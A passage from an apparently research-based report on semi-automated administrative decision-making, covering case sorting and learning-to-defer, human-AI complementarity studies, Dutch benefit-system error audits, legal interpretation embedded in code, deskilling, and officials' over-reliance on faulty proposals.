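Schmidt and van Besouw also point out a problem that sorting applications individually would not reveal. The law required the authority to consider the quality of the receiving water, so ten companies might each receive a licence while the water was still clean enough, and an eleventh with the same application might be refused. Rijkswaterstaat remained responsible for the correctness of the licences, as both the competent authority and the source of the program's expertise.

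The two kinds of division work well together. IHS, the Dutch housing ministry's system, handled 75 per cent of applications for housing assistance without an official, and in the other 25 per cent an official took part in some of the steps. Sorting alone would serve the woman in the invented case badly. Her whole claim would go to an official because her household and her missed appointment need one, and the official would also do the sums, which a program does better.

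### What sorting can gain

Much depends on how well claims are sorted. In a hypothetical office with 1,000 claims, for example, 800 are routine and 200 need judgment.

| | Claims | Official right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 90% (720) | 97% (776) |
| Needing judgment | 200 | 80% (160) | 60% (120) |
| Total right | 1,000 | 880 | 896 |

If the office sends every routine claim to the model and every other claim to an official, it gets 776 + 160 = 936 claims right. That is 40 more than the model alone and 56 more than the officials alone. The office would miss this gain if it looked only at the totals and gave every claim to the model because the model does better overall.

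Now suppose that the sorting sends a share *m* of each type to the wrong side. Each routine claim that goes to an official lowers the chance of a right decision by 7 percentage points, which costs 800 × 0.07 × *m* = 56*m* decisions. Each judgment claim that goes to the model lowers it by 20 points, which costs 200 × 0.20 × *m* = 40*m*. The number of right decisions is therefore

936 − 56*m* − 40*m* = 936 − 96*m*.

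With a tenth of each type in the wrong place, the office still gets about 926 right. Sorting continues to give better results than the model alone until about 42 per cent of each type is in the wrong place, where 96*m* = 40.

That tolerance depends on the missorted claims being typical of their type, which they may not be. A judgment claim may look routine because the important fact is missing from the file. If the model gets only 40 per cent of those claims right while officials still get 80 per cent right, the loss rises to 136*m* and the gain disappears when *m* reaches about 29 per cent.

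One misplaced judgment claim does nearly three times as much damage as one misplaced routine claim, so the office should send doubtful claims to an official. With these figures, an official should get any claim with more than about a 26 per cent chance of needing judgment, since 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.20) = 0.26. This means more work for officials. Missorting a tenth of each type leaves them with 260 claims, instead of the 200 they would have with perfect sorting.

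If the law requires an official to adopt every result, the figure of 936 also assumes that officials adopt the model's routine proposals unchanged, but they may change some of them.

### Training a model to hand over cases

The lawyers at Rijkswaterstaat sorted by hand. A program can also learn to do the sorting, an approach computer scientists call learning to defer. One part of the system predicts the right decision, and another, the deferral function, determines for each case whether to use that prediction or pass the case to a person.

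Training requires a measure of the loss from each choice. In a simple version, a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, whoever makes it, and handing a case to an official adds *c* for the official's time. A judgment claim in the invented office has an expected loss of 0.40 if the model keeps it and 0.20 + *c* if an official gets it, so the model should hand it over if *c* is below 0.20. A routine claim has an expected loss of 0.03 with the model and at least 0.10 with an official, so the model should keep it. The program is not given the types in advance, so it has to learn from the features of past cases where its own errors and the officials' errors tend to occur.

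*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) distinguishes two ways of training. Developers can train the predictor and the deferral function together, so that the predictor can specialise in the cases that are not deferred. Or they can train only the deferral function for a finished model, which would suit an authority that buys its model from a supplier. In both versions the exact loss is difficult to minimise, so the algorithms usually minimise an easier substitute.

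Data is probably the greater obstacle for an authority. Training needs cases for which both the right answer and what an official would decide are known. Archives contain the officials' decisions, but seldom an independent judgment of whether they were right. If the developers count every past decision as correct, the officials will appear never to make mistakes, and the system will refer too many cases to them.

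There is little good evidence for letting the model decide the cases it is confident about, though this would be simpler. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) paired 23 human experts with 16 AI agents in 24 matches of a question-answering game. When the person and the AI disagreed, which is when an official needs guidance, the AI's reported confidence was little better than chance at indicating which of them was right.

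Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied workflows in which one AI component writes an answer and another verifies it, over several rounds. Rules that released an answer after consistently high scores from the verifier either exceeded the permitted error rate of 5 per cent or released at most 1.3 per cent of the answers. In their method, human experts judge some outputs before the system goes into use. The method then sets the verifier's threshold and the number of attempts so that the system releases as many answers as possible while the error rate stays within the limit, with a stated level of statistical confidence.

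A public authority could use such a method to decide which proposals need only a light check. But the limit on errors applies to the released answers as a whole. If the overall error rate is 4 per cent, the rate among self-employed claimants, for example, could still be much higher. The authority would have to set a separate limit for each group to prevent that.

### When two are better than one

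Complementarity means that an official and a model together decide better than either would alone. Sorting achieves this by assigning each case to either the official or the model. Complementarity is harder to achieve when the official decides every case after seeing the model's proposal. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out the conditions for complementarity in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*

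If the decision always follows the official's own view and the model's proposal when they agree, only disagreements affect whether the two together do better than either alone. They do better than the model alone only if the official corrects more wrong proposals than he or she rejects right ones. They do better than the official alone only if the proposals correct more of the official's mistakes than they cause new ones.

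In the invented office, the model is wrong on 104 of the 1,000 claims. Suppose that officials see all its proposals, correct 50 of the wrong ones and wrongly change 30 of the right ones. The office then gets 896 + 50 − 30 = 916 claims right, more than the model or the officials would alone. If the officials wrongly change 60 instead, the office gets 886 right, which is still more than the 880 they would get alone but fewer than the 896 the model would.

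Campagner and colleagues also cite a mathematical result by Peng and others that a fixed rule based only on each side's overall accuracy generally cannot make the two do better together than either would alone. Officials who are told that the model is right 90 per cent of the time therefore also need something in the case at hand that shows when it is wrong. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which doctors corrected the model less when it was much more accurate than they were, and the advantage of having both could disappear. It helped when the doctors and the model made mistakes on different cases.

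### What the experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of the earlier experiments. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports 370 effects as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the results so that studies with different measures can be compared.

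People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss occurred mainly in tasks where participants chose between fixed options. Most administrative decisions are more like these tasks than like writing or drawing.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but worse than AI alone when AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study by Cabrera and others, in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate in two tasks. People classifying pictures of birds were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. The results probably differ because people who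 are good at a task also know better when to distrust the advice.

These averages are weak evidence about carefully divided decisions. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output, and only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance. Those three showed a small gain, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The average loss also varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect.

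The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. A reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that most of the studies did not tell participants whether their decisions were right. When participants received this feedback, explanations from the AI were associated with the person and the AI together doing better than the better of the two alone, and when they did not, with doing worse. Because this compares different studies, other differences between them could explain the result. Officials often learn of a mistake only if the claimant appeals, so they resemble the participants who received no feedback.

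In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone followed their 2024 review with an analysis restricted to generative AI, which produces text or other content. AI agents find and read new studies as they appear, and the analysis updates automatically. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they report 1,955 effects from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 effects, because few studies had tested the AI by itself.

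*AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, a kind of design that was almost absent from the earlier review. This is a correlation, and the researchers who divided the work may also have chosen tasks that were easy to divide.

Some recent experiments are more encouraging. The expert teams in the question-answering game beat both the experts and the AI agents working alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. That gain is relative to people working alone, which is a less strict test than the one Vaccaro and colleagues applied. In a second set of data, where the AI only gave one-way advice, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. An official who can question the model and add facts may get more from it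 than one who only receives a finished proposal, though none of these experiments involved legal cases.

### When departures from a rule are scarce

Any such division also assumes that officials can use their judgment whenever a case needs it, but in practice they may have to ration it. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) studies this in services for homeless people, where a caseworker places each household either in an emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which offers more support but has few places. A standing rule suggests one of the two, and the caseworker can override it.

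In their mathematical model, the caseworker has a limited number of overrides for a period. Whenever an override would help, the caseworker must choose whether to use one now or save it. The best policy is to override when the gain in the current case is at least as large as the expected value of saving the override for later.

The simplest example has two cases and one override. Suppose that half of all cases offer no gain and the other half offer a gain of 12. Keeping the override for the second case is worth 0.5 × 12 = 6 on average, so the caseworker should use it on the first case if that case offers a gain. Now suppose that half of all cases still offer no gain, but the gains in the other half are either 4 or 20, equally often. Keeping the override is still worth 6 on average, but the caseworker should now let a gain of 4 pass and wait. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad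 family of distributions, multiplying all gains by the same amount leaves the rate of overrides unchanged. The rate depends instead on the shape of the distribution, and caseworkers should be more willing to wait when rare cases offer very large gains.

The researchers compared the model with records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there did not yet use a formula, so the researchers reconstructed a typical rule from 34 characteristics of each household and counted every placement that differed from it as an override. When places in transitional housing had recently become free, caseworkers were less likely to deny it to a household for which the rule suggested it. Each additional departure from transitional housing in the previous week was associated with about 5 per cent lower odds of such a denial. The odds of any override were also 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday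 to Friday, though the researchers caution that staffing or a different mix of cases after the weekend could explain this. Because the caseworkers never saw the reconstructed rule, the records do not show how they would have treated a computer's proposal.

Rationing of this kind is defensible when there are not enough places for everyone, but it is much harder to justify for the woman's assistance claim. Whether she shares a household does not depend on how many other claims the official has already approved that week. An office that limits overrides, or gives officials so little time that they limit their own, would be refusing some people money they are legally entitled to.

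## Where partial automation goes wrong

A division of work that seems sensible in design can still fail when officials use the program every day. The best evidence comes from finished case files that Groothuis examined between 1999 and 2002. The files came from two Dutch systems, IHS for housing assistance and MR-ABW for general assistance. Researchers had previously tested legal expert systems in laboratories, but as far as Groothuis knew, nobody had studied their extensive use in an authority's daily work.

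She drew decisions at random and checked each file against her checklist of legal requirements. Errors could be in the content of the decision, its wording (mainly the reasons) or the procedure leading up to it. She also recorded whether the system supported the relevant task fully, partly (as with sanctions in MR-ABW) or not at all.

The housing sample contained 21 errors in 200 decisions, drawn from the 1,031,000 that the ministry made on first applications between July 1997 and July 1998. The assistance sample contained 25 errors in 30 decisions, drawn from the 1,145 that one municipality made on first applications in 1999.

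| System and level of support | Content | Wording | Procedure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHS, full support | 0 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| IHS, partial support | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| IHS, no support | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MR-ABW, full support | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MR-ABW, partial support | 5 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| MR-ABW, no support | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

### Housing assistance

IHS had produced millions of decisions since the late 1980s. Officials were involved in a quarter of the cases, where they entered the data the program required. The program then composed the letter, and nobody read it before it went out.

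None of the 200 decisions had an error of content. Groothuis attributes this to the housing rules, which were complicated but left no room for judgment, so the program could apply the same steps every time. The result is impressive, but a sample of 200 cannot rule out a low error rate. If 1.5 per cent of all decisions had been wrong, such a sample would still have contained no errors about one time in 20 (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That rate would have meant about 15,000 wrong decisions that year.

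All 16 wording errors came from the program's standard blocks of text. Some blocks left out steps in the reasoning, so applicants could not follow the grounds for the decision, which Dutch law requires the authority to give. If the sample was typical, about 82,000 letters that year had this fault. The ministry could have prevented most of these faults by rewriting a few paragraphs.

Of the five procedural errors, three occurred because the program failed to verify data when the law required it. The other two were typing mistakes by officials, which did not change the amount of assistance.

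The system therefore caused all 19 errors in the fully supported tasks, which shows that a program can carry out a whole task and still do it badly.

### General assistance

Officials using MR-ABW answered a series of questions and saw an intermediate conclusion after each answer. The program then exported a draft report and a draft decision to a word processor, where officials could edit them or print them unchanged. Groothuis discussed each of the 25 errors with the manager of the municipality's social security department, who agreed that there had been errors.

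Only one error occurred in a fully supported task. A parent with a child under five should have been allowed to keep part of their earnings but was not. The rule in the program was correct, and the official had probably answered one of the questions wrongly.

Eleven of the 16 errors in partly supported tasks concerned the reasons. Some drafts gave only part of the grounds, and others left important steps out of a calculation. The IHS letters had a similar fault, but nobody had been in a position to notice it. The officials using MR-ABW had the text open in a word processor and could have added what was missing, but they did not do so in any of these cases.

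The other five errors affected the content of decisions, and all five concerned sanctions. The officials used MR-ABW's draft text but did not consider the circumstances specified in article 14(2) of the General Assistance Act, a part of the task that was left to them.

The woman who missed an appointment because her child was ill could lose money in this way. Her official would enter the missed appointment, and the program would draft a paragraph cutting her benefit by 200 a month. The program had no question about her reasons, so the paragraph would leave out the illness but still look complete. An official who had to write the paragraph without a draft might have thought about her reasons. Partial support may therefore be worse than none for such a task, though the files are not enough to confirm this.

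The officials made the remaining eight errors in tasks the program didn't help with, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. Five errors were procedural, two concerned content and one concerned wording.

### What the counts leave open

Thirty decisions from one municipality are a small sample. Fewer than 25 of them may have been faulty, because one file can contain several of the 25 errors.

Groothuis concluded that users may rely too much on an expert system and fail to use their own knowledge. The sanction cases fit this explanation, but there was no comparison group of officials working without the program. Perhaps officials in that municipality had never paid much attention to claimants' circumstances. Files from before the program was introduced, or from a similar municipality that did not use it, would have helped to test this possibility.

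It is also unknown how many tasks of each type the files contained, so the counts cannot be treated as error rates. Suppose the 30 assistance files included 120 partly supported tasks and 240 unsupported ones. Officials would then have made errors in 13 per cent of the partly supported tasks (16 out of 120) and 3 per cent of the unsupported ones (8 out of 240). If the files included 480 partly supported tasks and 60 unsupported ones, the two rates would be reversed. The study establishes that officials left errors in partly supported tasks even though they had the means to correct them, but it does not establish that partial support is the most dangerous kind.

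IHS decisions contained fewer errors each, but they applied housing rules that required no judgement, while decisions under the General Assistance Act required a great deal. It would therefore also be unsafe to conclude from the errors that IHS was the better system.

### Mistakes in the exchange between official and program

After publishing the assistance results in *Expert system support and juridical quality* (Groothuis and Svensson, 2000), Svensson helped to investigate why a program with correct rules can still contribute to an incorrect decision. *The use of legal knowledge-based systems in public administration* (de Bruin, Prakken and colleagues, 2002) searched the literature for causes in the interaction between the program and its user, and used the resulting list to look for risks in a system that processed income-support claims in a Dutch municipality.

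The mistakes in Groothuis's files arose in the exchange between official and program, and they need different remedies. A check on the entry, such as a warning when the rent exceeds the income, can catch a mistyped figure, and a clearer question can prevent a misunderstanding. Neither would have helped with the incomplete reasons, where the official accepted a faulty text, or with the sanctions, where the official went no further than the program did. Correcting the program's legal rules would not have prevented any of these mistakes.

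Authorities still tend to treat the official's presence as the safeguard. Dutch public bodies describe their systems in a national Algorithm Register. Its *Process Knowledge Support* entry, updated in January 2026, covers a rule-based system used for assistance claims since 2004. The system prepares reports and decisions, and an employee always makes the final decision. Another registered system supposedly generates a "legally correct and complete decision and report" from a question-and-answer dialogue. One authority states in the register that the risks of its program are very small because staff can always intervene, and according to another entry, no risks are foreseen.

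These newer programs may have better texts and fewer gaps than MR-ABW did. But the officials in Groothuis's study could also intervene, and they did not do so in the 16 partly supported tasks that went wrong. An authority that relies on intervention should therefore find out how often its officials change a faulty draft. Experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice address the same problem more directly.

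### Answers that already contain a legal judgment

The error about the parent with a young child shows a weakness that remains even with full support. A program works from the official's answers, and an answer may already include a decision about the law. Prakken (2020), in *Is the Robot Judge Near?*, explains that someone must establish the facts and interpret them legally before a rule-based system can apply its rules. In his view, the system needs no person only if it can obtain the facts automatically and they need no interpretation. A speeding fine can meet both conditions, since a measured speed is enough to show that the driver broke the limit.

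Many cases that lawyers find routine do not meet the conditions for automation. Prakken's example is an online form for reporting internet fraud, where the victim writes what happened and the authority has to determine whether the seller used "cunning tricks". A tick-box could not replace the authority's judgment, because the victim lacks the legal knowledge to answer the question. Language models can now read the victim's story, which the programs Prakken discussed could not do reliably. But the authority must still decide what counts as a cunning trick before it can judge whether the model has read the story correctly.

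Developers often handle discretionary conditions by asking an official. Schartum notes that a program cannot represent discretion, so its developers may refer such a condition to manual processing or have someone enter "yes" or "no" for whether it is met. The second solution makes a legal conclusion look like any other item of data. "Date of birth: 3 May" and "Joint household: yes" appear side by side, although the official copied the first from a document and had to make a legal judgement to enter the second.

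A supervisor who checks the case can recalculate the woman's reduced rate of 714 and find no mistake, because the arithmetic follows from the "yes". To check the decision properly, the supervisor would also need to know which facts the official relied on and what the official thought a joint household was, but an entry screen that stores only the "yes" records neither.

The risk also grows with the number of answers. Suppose a proposal depends on five answers, officials get each right 97 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All five will be right in 0.97⁵, or about 86 per cent, of cases. Even a program that makes no mistakes of its own would therefore work from at least one wrong answer in about one case in seven. Some of those wrong answers would not affect the outcome, but the official could not tell from the calculation whether they did.

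### Interpretations that programmers settle in advance

Legal judgments enter the calculation through the program itself as well as through officials' answers. As Bing observed of the Norwegian housing aid, programmers choose between possible readings of the law before the first claim arrives. Schartum calls this work the transformation of legal sources and gives examples of how much it can determine.

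A benefit rule may use the word "week" without stating how many days a week has. Suppose a person receives 210 a week and loses a day's benefit for each day she is unavailable for work. She loses 30 a day if a week has seven days and 42 if it has five, a difference of 36 over three days. A programmer can create this difference just by typing a 5 or a 7, without anyone making an obvious legal decision.

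Another example is the term "retired person". If the authority wants to collect the data automatically, it has to choose which pension registers count. There may be a few large schemes and many small ones, and a person can belong to more than one. Someone whose only pension comes from a small scheme that the developers left out may never appear as retired. Schartum expects agencies to prefer a definition that fits the available registers, provided that it is a defensible interpretation.

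Schartum's fullest example is a Welsh definition of "partner", which includes unmarried couples who live together and treat each other as spouses. No register records how two people treat each other. He therefore tries out a definition that a computer could apply more easily, under which an unmarried couple must have been registered either at the same address for at least two years or as parents of the same child. A couple who moved in together last year and have no children would satisfy the first definition but not the second. An address register also cannot distinguish a couple from two friends who share a flat, so even the rewritten definition would need further information.

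Schartum wants legislators to choose openly between individual assessment, which costs more, and a formal test that a computer can apply, but he does not recommend that they adopt the narrower definition. If they enact individual assessment while demanding the savings of a formal test, the developers will have to make the choice for them.

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described the wider change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), drawing on Dutch student finance and traffic fines. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with people directly and have considerable discretion. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they enter cases into a computer that structures much of the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles most cases from beginning to end, and the staff who design and maintain the system hold the influence. Discretion moves from the officials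 who handle cases to system designers, legal policy staff and computer specialists. MR-ABW was of the screen-level type, and IHS was close to the system-level type.

This transfer can still occur under semi-automation, because being able to reject a result does not let an official change the interpretation behind it. Prakken points out that a rule-based system cannot produce arguments for one reading of a rule over another, or for not applying a rule in exceptional circumstances. The official can make an exception only by departing from the program's advice. An official who thinks the program's definition of a household is too broad must therefore work out the new rate and write the reasons without its help, which takes much more effort than accepting the proposal.

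Officials can depart more easily from an internal circular on how to interpret a term than from an interpretation written into a program. Such circulars are also usually written in response to problems that have already come up, as Schartum observes, whereas developers write their interpretations into the program before they have any experience of the cases it will handle.

Schartum considers having the authority publish these choices in ordinary language, in a semi-formal specification or as program code. The code is exact, but few people can read it. Ordinary language is less precise but the most useful for semi-automation, because an official can compare it with the case at hand. For example, a note beside the household question might explain that the program treats any regular payment towards the rent as a contribution.

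Publishing the interpretations does not settle what legal force they should have. If they are only the authority's view of the law, people can challenge them, and Schartum worries about the cost if even a small percentage do. With a caseload like IHS's, 1 per cent would mean over 10,000 challenges a year. Alternatively, the authority could adopt its interpretations as binding regulations after public consultation, or the legislature could settle the main ones in the statute. Both options give affected people a say before the program is used, but they also make it harder for an individual official to set aside a mistaken interpretation.

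### Harder work with less practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified another problem with partial automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with the control of industrial processes. She argued that designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they do not know how to automate, which are usually the difficult ones. People also have to supervise the machine and take over when it fails, using skills they no longer practise. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on years of manual work, but their successors cannot. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

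An official who has calculated hundreds of benefit claims by hand is likely to notice when a draft letter omits a step, but a new colleague who has only seen the program's total may not know the step exists. Sorting whole cases makes this worse, because officials receive only the hard claims and never see the ordinary ones that might have taught them what is unusual. The eight errors in MR-ABW's unsupported tasks are equally consistent with such a loss of skill and with officials never having learned the rules, and Groothuis did not measure their knowledge over time.

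More direct evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. Because the study was observational, a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from assessing a household, so an office can infer little from the size of the effect about what to expect.

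An office can guard against the risk by having officials decide some claims without the program and then compare their answers with its proposal. This gives them practice in the calculation and the law. It also shows the office how well its officials decide unaided, a comparison the Dutch file studies lacked.

### Finding and dealing with partly supported tasks

The office cannot easily tell from the program's screens that a task is only partly supported, because the unsupported part does not appear there. It should therefore start from the list of tasks the law requires and work through the following checks.

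1. **Compare each task with the program.** Write down which questions, calculations and texts the program provides for it, and which legal requirements they leave out.
2. **Trace every sentence of the draft decision back to an entry or a rule.** If the program can impose a sanction without any entry about the person's circumstances, it supports that task only partly.
3. **Mark the questions that need a legal judgment.** For an answer such as "joint household", the program should also store the facts behind it.
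4. **List the interpretations in the program.** Record who chose each definition and register, and which other readings were defensible.
5. **Check finished files.** For each requirement, count how often it applied as well as how often the official missed it.
6. **Repeat the checks when the law or the program changes.** Groothuis also recommends studying complaints and court judgments and adjusting the program or its instructions where necessary.

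The fifth check works better with a separate sample for each important requirement. If officials overlook a claimant's circumstances in a tenth of all sanctions, a sample of 30 sanction files has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one such error (1 − 0.9³⁰). But 30 files drawn from all claims might include only six sanctions, and the chance would then be about 47 per cent (1 − 0.9⁶).

Once the office has found a gap, it can complete the support, prompt the official to do the missing part, or withdraw the support. The table shows how these choices apply to three tasks in the assistance claim.

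| Task | Complete the support | Prompt the official | Withdraw the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the amount | Print every step of the calculation | Ask the official to check the steps against the payslips | Have the official write the explanation |
| Decide on a joint household | Possible only where a fixed rule settles the case | Ask for the facts about costs and chores before the answer | Remove the question and let the official enter a reasoned finding |
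| Impose a sanction | Not possible, because the law requires someone to weigh the circumstances | Ask what the claimant said and how much weight it deserves before showing a draft | Remove the draft text |

Extending the program to cover the missing part is best when fixed rules govern that part. This would have dealt with the incomplete calculations in both of Groothuis's studies, since the program already had the figures. The office must then test the new text carefully, because any error will recur in every similar case.

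When a rule contains open-textured terms or leaves room for discretion, a prompt keeps the judgment with the official. Its timing matters, because an official who has already seen a finished sanction paragraph may treat a later question about circumstances as a formality. The Norwegian welfare administration's stopping points could serve as a model, provided that the official has to enter the relevant facts, since an official could quickly tick a box labelled "circumstances considered" without considering them.

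Withdrawing the support makes sense when the draft is likely to mislead and the office cannot find a workable prompt. Officials then need more time and may treat similar claimants less consistently. Withdrawal is also not a safe default, because officials made eight errors without any help. An office that withdraws a sanction text should at least give its officials the wording of the law and a few decided cases.

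Groothuis also suggests training users to recognise the risk of relying too much on the system. Training is worthwhile, but officials must still remember in every claim what the program leaves out. An on-screen reminder would be much more reliable, such as "Claimant's reasons: not yet considered" displayed beside the sanction until the official has dealt with them.

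## How officials respond to right and wrong proposals

Groothuis found faulty drafts that officials had left unchanged, but she could not tell from the finished files how closely anyone had read them. Experiments can come closer to measuring this, because researchers know which proposals are wrong and can count how many people accept them.

Officials can make two kinds of mistake with a proposal. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong proposal that the official could have recognised as wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting a right proposal and deciding wrongly. An override is any decision that departs from the proposal, so it may correct a mistake or create one.

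How often officials agree with a model reveals little about how often they accept its wrong proposals or reject its right ones. In the invented office, officials corrected 50 wrong proposals and changed 30 right ones, so they agreed with the model on 92 per cent of the 1,000 claims and got 916 right. Officials who overrode 80 proposals at random would agree with it just as often, but they would correct only about 8 wrong proposals and change about 72 right ones, leaving about 833 claims right.

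For this reason, some figures from practice are hard to interpret. The program RisCanvi estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that its users agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time, although its positive predictive value is only 18 per cent, meaning that about 18 of every 100 prisoners predicted to reoffend do so. These figures could reflect serious over-reliance, but they do not establish it, because the agreement rate also covers prisoners rated as low risk, perhaps correctly, and does not show how often staff accepted wrong ratings.

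### Early experiments with expert systems

Dutch researchers were studying reactions to computer advice when municipalities were using programs like MR-ABW. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, asked 84 participants to judge advice from expert systems and human advisers. The participants considered the expert systems more objective and rational than the human advisers, even though both gave the same argument. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and took the form of if-then rules.

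People may hold these opinions about advice without acting on them. Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, looked at what people did when the advice was wrong. Of 71 participants, 36 agreed with the wrong advice every time and 35 disagreed at least once. Those who always agreed reported less mental effort, found the cases easier and did worse on questions about what they had read.

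Dijkstra explained this with the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion in which people sometimes weigh an argument and sometimes rely on a simple cue, such as the reputation of its source. The recall scores support this explanation better than the reports of effort do, because someone who had studied the advice and found it convincing should have remembered it. But the participants' own answers determined which group they were in, so people with little interest in the task may have both agreed more and remembered less, whatever they thought of computers. The group that disagreed also includes anyone who objected once and accepted everything else.

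Even so, the explanation would fit the sanctions in Groothuis's files, where officials went no further than the draft.

### Immigration cases with and without support

*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2020) used a task much closer to administrative work. Participants decided 30 applications for asylum or a residence permit, based on the rules of the Dutch immigration service. They worked without support, with a rule-based system ("business rules") whose rules and data they could inspect, or with a machine-learning model that gave a recommendation and an estimate of its certainty. Half of each system's suggestions were wrong.

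The table gives the average number of correct decisions out of 30.

| Participants | No support | Machine learning | Business rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Experienced | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Participants did better with support than without it, which is surprising because the suggestions were right only half the time. Since participants could only grant or reject an application, such suggestions were about as informative as a coin toss. The 2.6 extra correct decisions with business rules therefore probably came from seeing the rules, which directed participants to the conditions that mattered.

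The averages also put an upper limit on over-reliance. Participants with business rules made 4.2 mistakes on average. Even if every mistake came from accepting a wrong suggestion, that would be 4.2 of the 15 wrong ones, or 28 per cent. The corresponding limit for machine learning is 5.35 out of 15, or 36 per cent. Participants missed some errors, but on average they rejected most of the wrong suggestions in both cases.

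An office should not expect its officials to reject wrong proposals at the same rate as the study's participants. Most participants were master's students, and the "experienced" ones had applied for a visa or permit themselves. The researchers also left out cases where the right answer was contested. Most importantly, people have good reason to check a system that is wrong half the time, whereas officials who see one wrong proposal in 30 would probably be less suspicious.

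### Screeners who saw faulty scores

The best evidence that trained staff can catch a computer's mistakes comes from Allegheny County. Its call screeners see the Allegheny Family Screening Tool's score, from 1 to 20, when they decide whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. If the score for the risk that a child will be placed outside the home is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and screeners need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

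After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a technical fault made some database queries return zero, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. Researchers could not ethically have shown them wrong scores on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

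The screeners paid attention to the tool. Among reports whose recalculated score qualified for the mandatory label, they investigated 58 per cent before the tool was introduced and 71 per cent afterwards. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports that carried the label, but 57 per cent of those that carried it because of a faulty score.

The screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores but only 15 per cent of the others, so the screeners had apparently recognised real problems.

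The result for the mandatory label is less impressive, since the screeners still investigated most of the reports that wrongly carried it. Some of those decisions may still have been right, because the score is only one consideration and what the caller says can justify an investigation by itself. The recalculated score is also only a better estimate and does not establish what was happening in the family.

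De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners could still look at the county's records themselves, where they could find an earlier incident even if the tool had counted it as zero. The screeners had also learned to read these records before the tool existed. It is uncertain whether screeners who joined later, and had always worked with a score, would have done as well.

### Monitors who left the largest errors alone

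In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found nearly the opposite. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a national mathematics test. For each pupil, they saw nine characteristics, such as family economic status and favourite subject, and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. One group of 184 could adjust the recommendation before submitting it.

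These participants adjusted recommendations with large errors less often than those with small errors, and made smaller changes when they did. Overall, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

One likely reason is that the participants had no information beyond what the model used. Suppose a pupil's profile suggests a rank near the 60th percentile, but the pupil came in at the 20th. The model's error is large because the profile is misleading, and it misleads a person in the same way, so a recommendation of 60 looks reasonable. The screeners in Allegheny County had the telephone call and the original records, which gave them a chance to notice that something was wrong.

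The participants who could adjust the recommendation were also more confident in their predictions, at 48 points out of 100 compared with 41 for those who had to submit it unchanged. They chose the model over the human adviser more often too, about 73 per cent of the time compared with 66. Being able to intervene can therefore make people more comfortable with a system without improving its results.

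### Following advice that fits existing beliefs

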